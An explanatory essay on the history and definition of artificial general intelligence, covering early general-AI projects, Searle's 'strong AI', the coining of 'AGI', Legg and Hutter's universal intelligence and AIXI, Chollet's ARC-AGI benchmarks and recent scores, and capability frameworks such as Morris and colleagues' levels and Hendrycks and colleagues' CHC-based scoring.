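### Projects that kept the general aim

The Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government launched in 1982, kept part of the founders' ambition. Its engineers wanted computers that drew logical conclusions from stored knowledge and that people could address in ordinary language. They based their designs on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for what follows from them. The project produced parallel computers and software, but not machines that could converse and reason broadly. It had more effect on Japan's rivals, as American, British and European governments responded with programmes of their own. Haigh credits Feigenbaum with a very successful campaign to present the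 project as an economic threat to the United States.

Cyc was an attempt to give a computer common sense. If someone says "Ana spilled her coffee and ran to the tap", a listener assumes, without being told, that the coffee was hot and that she wanted cold water. Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, thought that people would have to enter such knowledge by hand at first, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. After that, he expected the system to know enough to learn the rest from books and newspapers.

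That transition never happened. Haigh suggests this may be partly because nobody could make so large a body of knowledge consistent. A private company took over the project in 1994, and Cyc grew to 30 million rules. Lenat had aimed for breadth, but his method still relied on people writing down what the machine should know. Lighthill had said the same of narrower programs.

Allen Newell, who had helped create GPS, returned to general problem solving with Soar, which he developed with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom from the early 1980s. Their 1987 paper was called *SOAR: An Architecture for General Intelligence*. An architecture in this sense is the set of mechanisms that stays the same while the knowledge they use changes from task to task.

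Like GPS, Soar uses operators to move from one state of a problem to another. Rules propose operators and set preferences among them. If two moves in a puzzle look equally good and no rule favours either, Soar has reached an "impasse", and choosing between the moves becomes a new subgoal. It might try each in simulation and find that one leads to a dead end. It then stores the result as a new rule, a process called "chunking", so it can choose immediately in similar situations later. GPS also created subgoals, but it did not learn from solving them. Newell's team used Soar to reproduce part of XCON, to show that one architecture could do both general search and expert work.

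Newell thought psychology had a similar problem with specialisation. In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), he argued that psychologists had too many small theories, each fitted to a few experiments. He wanted a single set of mechanisms to explain memory, learning, problem solving and skilled action, and he offered Soar as a candidate. Soar could use the same mechanisms across many tasks, but researchers still had to give it much of the knowledge each task required.

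### Searle's "strong AI"

In his 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle contrasted "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, with "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him questions written in Chinese characters. He looks up the shapes in the rule book and passes back the characters it specifies. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since a computer also manipulates symbols by following rules, Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, rule book and paper might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered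 that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not know what the symbols meant.

Searle was asking whether a machine understands, not how many things it can do. His main example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories, such as one about a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant. If that program really understood its stories, it would support strong AI despite knowing about almost nothing else, but a machine that could do every human job without understanding anything would be no evidence for it.

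Later writers often used "strong AI" to mean broad, human-level ability. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, contrasted it with "narrow AI". This usage mixes Searle's question about minds with a separate question about abilities, and it makes evidence of a machine's ability look like evidence of understanding.

### Calls to return to human-level AI

Some of the field's most senior figures thought it had become too specialised. Nils Nilsson of Stanford argued in *Eye on the Prize* (1995) that AI had moved from general-purpose programs to "performance programs" with expertise in limited areas. He expected the field to return soon to building general systems, which would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do. In 2005 he proposed testing for human-level AI by measuring the share of human jobs that machines could do.

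McCarthy made a similar complaint in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, which began as a lecture in 1996. He thought slow progress and pressure for useful results had led many people to redefine AI in ways that left the hard parts to humans. A chess program's designers decide in advance which facts matter, but nobody does that in ordinary life, where a person planning a journey may have to deal with a strike, a lost ticket or a sick child. McCarthy wanted programs that could cope with such open-ended situations.

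Minsky was blunter, saying in a 2003 speech that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". He also criticised students for building small robots when they could have been working on common-sense reasoning. His remark unfairly dismissed the progress in speech recognition and machine learning. But he, McCarthy and Nilsson were criticising the direction of the field, and success at separate tasks did not refute that criticism. They mostly called the goal "human-level AI". The name that eventually spread, "AGI", came from people with less standing in the field.

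### Who coined "artificial general intelligence"?

The earliest well-documented definition of AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed building of objects molecule by molecule. He feared that self-copying factories and advanced AI would start an arms race too fast for governments to control.

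Gubrud thought that people limited the speed of weapons production. Even when they believe in a war they get tired and make mistakes, and sometimes they refuse to take part. Machines had already replaced some kinds of human labour, but full automation would require "a general replacement for the human brain". An army with such a replacement could design, build and operate its weapons without waiting for anyone. He therefore defined advanced artificial general intelligence by three requirements:

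- It must "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".
- It must be able to acquire general knowledge and reason with it.
- It must be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

Gubrud added that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious". His definition therefore has little to do with Searle's strong AI. It resembles later definitions based on the work a machine can do, except that his examples included running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. It sets no upper limit, so it would also cover what people now call superintelligence.

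The paper had little influence on AI researchers, and others came up with the term independently about five years later. Ben Goertzel tells the story in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011). Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. Goertzel thought their working title, *Real AI*, was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked it better than the other suggestions. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

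Goertzel dates the book to 2005 in his post, but its publisher, Springer, gives 2007. Springer's date is safer because Goertzel was recalling events several years later, and he also put the second AGI conference in 2010, when it took place in 2009. The long gap between editing the book and publishing it may have added to the confusion.

Dictionaries disagree about the term's origin too. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use to 1989 but gives no quotation or source, so it is unclear whether the writer had a definite concept in mind or just put "artificial" in front of "general intelligence", a phrase psychologists had used since the early twentieth century. Dictionary.com dates *artificial general intelligence* to 2005–10, which Gubrud's paper shows is too late. A use in 1989 is quite possible, but it would not change the account of how the term spread through Legg and Goertzel.

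### What the new name was for

The word "general" distinguished the goal from narrow AI. Goertzel also wanted to avoid the term "strong AI", partly because Searle had used it to mean something else. He also thought its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built impressive specialised systems, and gave Deep Blue's strength at chess as an example.

Goertzel also liked that "AGI" recalled the "g factor", or general intelligence, in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and g is a statistical measure of what the results have in common. But g describes differences between people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain, so the comparison with machines is limited. Deep Blue's skill at chess, for example, gave it no advantage at anything else.

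Goertzel acknowledged that the name had problems. He wrote that no real system could be completely general, because each would be better at some problems than others. "Intelligence" was also poorly defined, and Legg had helped collect more than seventy definitions of it. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed a mathematical measure of intelligence, but researchers could agree to work on AGI without accepting that measure or agreeing on another test.

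A small community formed around the name. Its members held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and their first full conference at the University of Memphis in 2008. The conference has taken place every year since, and a journal followed in 2009. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among computer scientists frustrated with the direction of their field.

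Many mainstream researchers remained sceptical. In their introduction to the papers from the 2006 workshop, Pei Wang and Goertzel answered common objections, including that there was no such thing as general intelligence, that special-purpose systems would always work better, and that it was too early to try. Decades of experience supported the last two objections, since XCON had made money and GPS had not. That experience could show that narrow systems were the better investment at the time, but not that general ones were impossible.

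The mainstream gave the newcomers some recognition. The main American AI society sponsored several of the early AGI conferences, and Google hosted the one in 2011. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote a few sentences about AGI in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, published at the end of 2009. They presented it as a subfield of AI, although it had been the goal of the whole field in the 1950s.

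## Can general intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. It has no clear meaning for a machine that multiplies millions of numbers in a second but cannot recognise a cat. Several researchers have therefore looked for a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a rat and a computer.

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter produced the most ambitious definition that does not refer to humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what those definitions had in common. They settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they then expressed as a formula.

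### Environments and rewards

In the formula, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses whether zero, one or two of them will land heads, and keeps both coins if it is right. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so the agent should always guess one. If the coins keep landing heads, an intelligent agent will suspect that they are biased and switch to guessing two. Nobody tells the agent about the bias, so a good score depends on learning.

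Legg and Hutter used rewards instead of instructions because they wanted a method that would also work for machines without language. An experimenter can't explain a task to a rat, but can give it food when it does the right thing. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that an agent may score badly because it never worked out what the task was.

The agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Legg and Hutter considered making later rewards count for less, as researchers often do. But any fixed rate of discounting limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan, and planning five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead allowed only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

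### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter included every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they could not all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights using Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

An intelligence test might ask which number follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10. However, the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter regarded the preference for 10 as part of intelligence, so they gave simple environments more weight, which rewards agents that share this preference.

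They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have a low K because a very short program can print them, while a trillion digits with no pattern have a high K because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. The K of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K).

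The universal intelligence of an agent π is the sum of its values in all the environments μ, each multiplied by that environment's weight:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

Deep Blue scores very highly at chess, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight. Legg and Hutter compared Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 per cent of the time and acts at random otherwise. This program would play chess very badly but would score higher than Deep Blue overall, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

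Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score on their measure of universal intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so they thought some learning programs might score higher. The measure therefore does not treat people as the standard, but it could give a high score to a machine that was useless at everything people care about.

### A toy case with two environments

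Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. X has a complexity of 2 bits, so its weight is 2^(−2), or 1/4. Y has a complexity of 4 bits, so its weight is 1/16. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y. Agent B's expected reward is 0.6 in X and 0.8 in Y.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| X is simpler (X 2 bits, Y 4 bits) | 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/16 = **0.231** | 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/16 = **0.200** |
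| Y is simpler (X 4 bits, Y 2 bits) | 0.9 × 1/16 + 0.1 × 1/4 = **0.081** | 0.6 × 1/16 + 0.8 × 1/4 = **0.238** |

A wins in the first row even though B has the higher plain average, 0.7 against 0.5. Swapping the two complexities makes B win easily, although neither agent has changed.

The complexity of an environment depends partly on the language used to write its program. Chess is a short program in a language with a built-in command for setting up a chessboard, but a much longer one in a language without that command. Legg and Hutter called the machine that runs the programs the reference machine, and acknowledged that changing it could change the relative intelligence of agents.

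Their partial defence was that a translator program can convert one language into another, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator to any K. That makes little difference for long programs. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. In the toy case, shifts of two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

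### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It works as follows:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K).
2. After each observation and reward, it rules out the hypotheses that the evidence contradicts and gives more weight to those that predicted it well.
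3. For each action it could take, it works out every possible future under every remaining hypothesis, and how likely each future is.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

AIXI is optimal because it maximises the same weighted average that the formula measures. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the theory of AIXI.

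AIXI can still fail in a particular environment. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger points to a series of $10 notes and hands each one over if the player says "yes". After twelve rounds, any intelligent player would say "yes" again, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter would still call "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given what the player knew.

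Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces some result, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs may still be running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Even if K were available, AIXI would have to consider too many futures for any real computer. AIXI is therefore a theoretical limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places it at the far end of a scale that also includes superintelligence.

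The score is also impossible to compute exactly. Legg and Veness looked for a practical test based on it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Any such test has to use a limited sample of environments, and someone has to choose the language that determines which environments count as simple.

### How much depends on the language

Hutter later helped show that the choice of language is a bigger problem than the 2007 paper suggested. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed languages in which AIXI behaves absurdly. In one, the environment with the most weight looks normal as long as the agent follows a certain fixed policy, but if the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter called "hell".

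AIXI would obey the policy for as long as doing so brought some reward. Disobeying once would show whether hell was real, but the expected loss of reward is too large for AIXI to try it. And since the environment looks normal while AIXI obeys, its observations never make hell less likely. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and the policy gets only every third digit right. AIXI would still follow it and score 1/3, while an agent that guessed at random would score 1/2.

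An AIXI built on one language can therefore score close to the minimum when testers use another. Leike and Hutter also showed that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some language puts its score very close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This result doesn't depend on the language. However, Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

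Legg and Hutter originally replied that the reference machine should be simple. They expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well in many environments. The toy case gives this some support, because an agent that scored 0.9 in both X and Y would beat A and B whatever the weights. But when agents have different strengths, their ranking can still change with the choice of machine, and most real comparisons involve such agents.

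Nobody has found a principled way to choose the machine either. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for the machines that other machines can imitate most easily and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another suggestion is to accept only languages with a short translator to and from some standard language, but someone must still choose the standard. This rule may also fail to exclude the bad languages, because Leike and Hutter estimate that the translators can be quite short when the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

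Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. Such an agent would sometimes disobey the policy and discover that hell was not real. But Leike and Hutter warned that one agent of this kind must take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also improves only the agent, and the score still depends on the language as much as before.

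Some critics reject the use of Occam's razor altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but not the appeal to simplicity. The objection has some force, since the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well can still be false. But an infinite set of environments has to be weighted somehow, so critics who reject weighting by simplicity have to justify a different weighting.

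### Is "general" a well-defined property?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that Legg and Hutter ask for something impossible. It cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, by which all learning methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. It also argues that a machine with finite energy could devote almost none to each of infinitely many tasks.

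The theorem does not really refute Legg and Hutter, because they give problems different weights, and with those weights some agents do better than others. The argument about energy is stronger because it applies to every machine that anyone could build. It shows that no real system will do well on every problem, but a scale can still be useful if no system reaches the top.

*The Relativity of AGI* offers formal proofs that "general" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and how much time and computing power the system may use. In the toy case, neither A nor B can be called more general until the weights are fixed.

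A second result is that a small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as general. Suppose a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on everything except one rare type that makes up 5 per cent of them. It just passes, but it would fail if the rare type rose to 5.1 per cent. This is partly because the threshold is sharp, and it would worry a developer much less if the score were reported on a scale.

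A third result is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. This follows from a general limit on what programs can work out about the behaviour of other programs. Testers can still gather good statistical evidence about a particular system, which is all they do for people.

### Wang's definition: adapting with too little of everything

Pei Wang, who edited the 2006 AGI workshop papers with Goertzel, based his definition on the limits that AIXI leaves out. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He has held versions of this view since the 1990s and defended it at length in a 2019 paper, *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*.

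In Wang's definition, a system has insufficient resources when its processing power is limited and it must respond in time, and insufficient knowledge when it must cope with tasks and facts that its designers did not foresee. A doctor in an emergency department faces both problems when a patient arrives with an unfamiliar combination of symptoms and the test results will come too late to help.

By Wang's definition, a program that sorts lists perfectly by a fixed method has no intelligence, because its designer has already supplied everything it needs. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by Legg and Hutter's measure, has none either. It begins without knowing which environment it is in, but it has unlimited computing power.

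Wang's definition applies to any kind of system and avoids the objection about finite energy. Its weakness is that it provides no way to measure intelligence, so it can't be used to rank two systems that both adapt under pressure, even if one adapts much better. A system could also meet the definition and still be bad at nearly everything, which Wang accepts because he distinguishes intelligence from skill at solving problems.

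### Chollet's definition: learning efficiently

In 2019, François Chollet proposed a definition that accounts for limits and is also meant to be measurable. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, intelligence is "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system knows before it starts), experience (the practice or data it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the final test differs from anything it has met).

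Chollet did not measure skill directly because, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, a program can become excellent at a task without being able to learn anything else. If one program plays chess well after 50 games and another needs 50 million to reach the same standard, the first is more intelligent by his definition, provided they started with the same knowledge. Roughly, his formula divides the generalisation difficulty a system overcomes by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience, and averages the result over many tasks.

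Chollet also measured these quantities by the lengths of programs, so nobody can compute them exactly. His definition also needs a range of tasks, and he chose tasks that people can do. Goldfeder and colleagues object that he calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction. It seems fairer to read the qualification as specifying which tasks he means. Still, the definition depends on humans again once someone has to build a test.

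### How an ARC puzzle tests it

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that each puzzle has a different rule and that solvers need very little prior knowledge.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first example might have an input with three blue shapes, made of one, three and five squares, and an output in which the five-square shape is red. In the second example, the blue shapes have two and four squares, and the four-square shape turns red. The solver then gets a new grid with shapes of three and six squares, and should colour the six-square shape red.

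If the five-square shape were at the bottom of the first grid, "colour the lowest shape red" would fit that example too. The second example can rule out that rule by putting the larger shape at the top. The solver's experience is limited to these two examples. It needs to recognise objects and compare their sizes, but does not need words or facts about the world, so the puzzle requires few priors. Because the rule is new, the solver cannot recall the answer.

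People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version scored 97 and 98 per cent. Every puzzle in the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public without special training.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games with no instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on both success and the number of actions, so a system that finishes a level by trying everything loses marks.

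ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, based its standard for efficiency on human performance. It had about 500 members of the public play the games, and used the median number of actions among those who finished each level. This fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### The scores

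AI systems at first scored very low on each of the last two versions, but then improved much faster than on most earlier tests. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By December 2025 the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6 per cent. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent.

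When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the leading models, 0.50 per cent, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
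| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figures are for the Sol version of GPT-5.6 and the Astra versions of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent in November. It lists both models above 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

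Smaller systems have improved too. ARC Prize runs a competition in which programs must work without internet access on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using an open-source model and a single graphics card. The entry kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out.

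### Why the two setups give different scores

A harness is the software that sends a model each new grid and carries out its actions. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each step. The adapted harness preserves this hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

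ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. The adapted harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. This is arguably closer to the human test, since people could remember why they had made their last move. But it is harder to compare companies' models when each has its own setup.

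A harness can also supply part of the method. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95 per cent. The researchers also reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which helped but probably doesn't explain most of the gain. In Chollet's terms, the harness gives the model a useful prior. Lighthill said in 1973 that people had supplied much of the intelligence in successful programs, and a similar question arises about the people who designed this harness.

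### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it kept that position after Astra's results. The games are small, their rules never vary at random, and each has a definite goal. Much of what people learn to do is less well defined. Someone starting a business or bringing up a child has to decide what to aim for, and may not find out for years whether it was a good choice.

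ARC Prize's definition also covers any skill a human can acquire, and a few dozen games test very few of them.

The results are still strong evidence of progress in learning. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that an AI system that could finish the games would still need many more actions than a person. With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

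But actions within a game are only one part of what Chollet meant by experience. The score leaves out what Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text and other data, and what the human players had spent years learning about the world. Vakde trained a small model from scratch, mostly on ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half. It scored 44 per cent on the first version of ARC and 7 per cent on the second, far below the best large language models, but it used a tiny fraction of their training data. The small model might rank higher under Chollet's definition than its scores suggest, but nobody knows how to measure everything a large model learned before its first puzzle.

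## Can AGI be defined by matching the human mind?

Chollet's puzzles compare machines with people on a single ability, learning. Other researchers want to compare them across the full range of human mental abilities, and to call a system AGI when it matches people in all or nearly all of them. This is closer to what most people mean by "human-level", but it requires an agreed list of abilities and a test for each. Researchers also have to decide how to classify a system that excels at some abilities but does very badly at others.

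### The principles behind the Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues built their grid of performance and generality after reviewing nine earlier definitions and related ideas. They drew six principles from the review:

- A definition should cover what a system can do, not how it does it.
- It should include both generality and performance.
- It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
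- A system that can do the tasks should qualify even if nobody has put it to use.
- The tasks should resemble things people value in real life, even if that makes them harder to score.
- There should be several levels on the way to AGI, not a single finishing line.

The second principle is a reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues objected that attempting mathematics is not enough if the answers are often wrong. The fourth principle keeps legal and social obstacles out of the definition, since a medical AI system is no less capable if a regulator bans it from hospitals.

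A scale with several levels can also include rival definitions. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at "Emerging", the lowest level that involves AI. "Competent", the 50th percentile of skilled adults, fits many of the other definitions. They thought OpenAI's definition was closest to "Exceptional", the 99th percentile, which they originally called "Virtuoso". Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore just mean different levels.

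Morris and colleagues call their ratings of particular systems approximate, and some are hard to reconcile with their own rules. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" because its pictures were better than most people could draw, although their scale calls for a comparison with people who have the skill. They did not place it in the next level because it made mistakes such as drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. They also thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users struggled to write prompts that produced its best results.

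The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update rates AI as "Emerging", not "Competent". But the passage containing that rating still describes the models of September 2023, so the rating is weak evidence about the models of 2025.

Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, including open-ended ones that need human judges, but they did not propose a test themselves. Aguilera Briones objects that no procedure fixes how the levels or tasks would change, and that control over them stays with Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, would then have a say in what counts as success.

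### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale describes how people and AI divide work. At Level 0, a person does everything. At Level 1 the AI system is a tool, such as a grammar checker, and at Level 2 it is a consultant that does something substantial when asked, such as summarising a set of documents. At Level 3 the two collaborate as equals. At Level 4 the system leads and people give feedback or do smaller parts of the job, and at Level 5 it works on its own.

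More capable systems make the higher levels possible. Morris and colleagues expected Level 5 to require at least an Exceptional AGI, partly because an agent at that level must act as people intend without constant supervision and consult them when necessary. Running unsupervised for a long time would not be enough to qualify an agent for Level 5.

### Is generality all or nothing?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to the grid's two columns because they want to forecast what effects an AI agent will have, and for that they need to know how narrow or how general it is. Their alternative has five grades, plus a zero for a system that cannot do anything:

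| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | Master a group of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Succeed in several areas that need different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work |
| G.4 | Succeed in most areas of human thought |
| G.5 | Do every human mental task |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, which plays only Go, at G.1. Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi, which seems to make it G.2. Morris and colleagues put both programs in the "narrow" column, so their grid doesn't show this difference.

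The objection applies more to the grid than to the thinking behind it, because Morris and colleagues treat generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. The five grades also lack a standard for how well an agent must do a task to have mastered it. Researchers could combine the grades with the percentiles, but they would still have to decide what counts as one area of thought. A system that can read, write and translate has mastered three areas or one, depending on how they divide up language.

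### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues define an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) of its mental abilities. To measure both, they took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological theory that underlies most modern IQ tests.

Psychologists developed CHC through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test results that rise and fall together. People who are good at continuing a series of numbers, for example, tend to be good at puzzles with abstract shapes. Psychologists infer that both tests draw on one broad ability, which they call fluid reasoning. The theory has dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and the general factor, g, at the top.

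*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out those that depend on a body, such as smell, touch and movement, and arranged the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
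| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the topic of yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
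| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat shape cannot fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Thirteen of those points came from mathematics and reasoning. Another ten, a third of the gain, came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the version in the comparison could not handle images or sound.

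The framework lists tasks rather than fixed questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, and hope their descriptions are clear enough for readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

A score of 100 is harder to get than the definition suggests, and most well-educated adults would probably fall short of it. The sample questions ask about the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that scoring 100 means mastering every area they test, which is more than a college degree guarantees.

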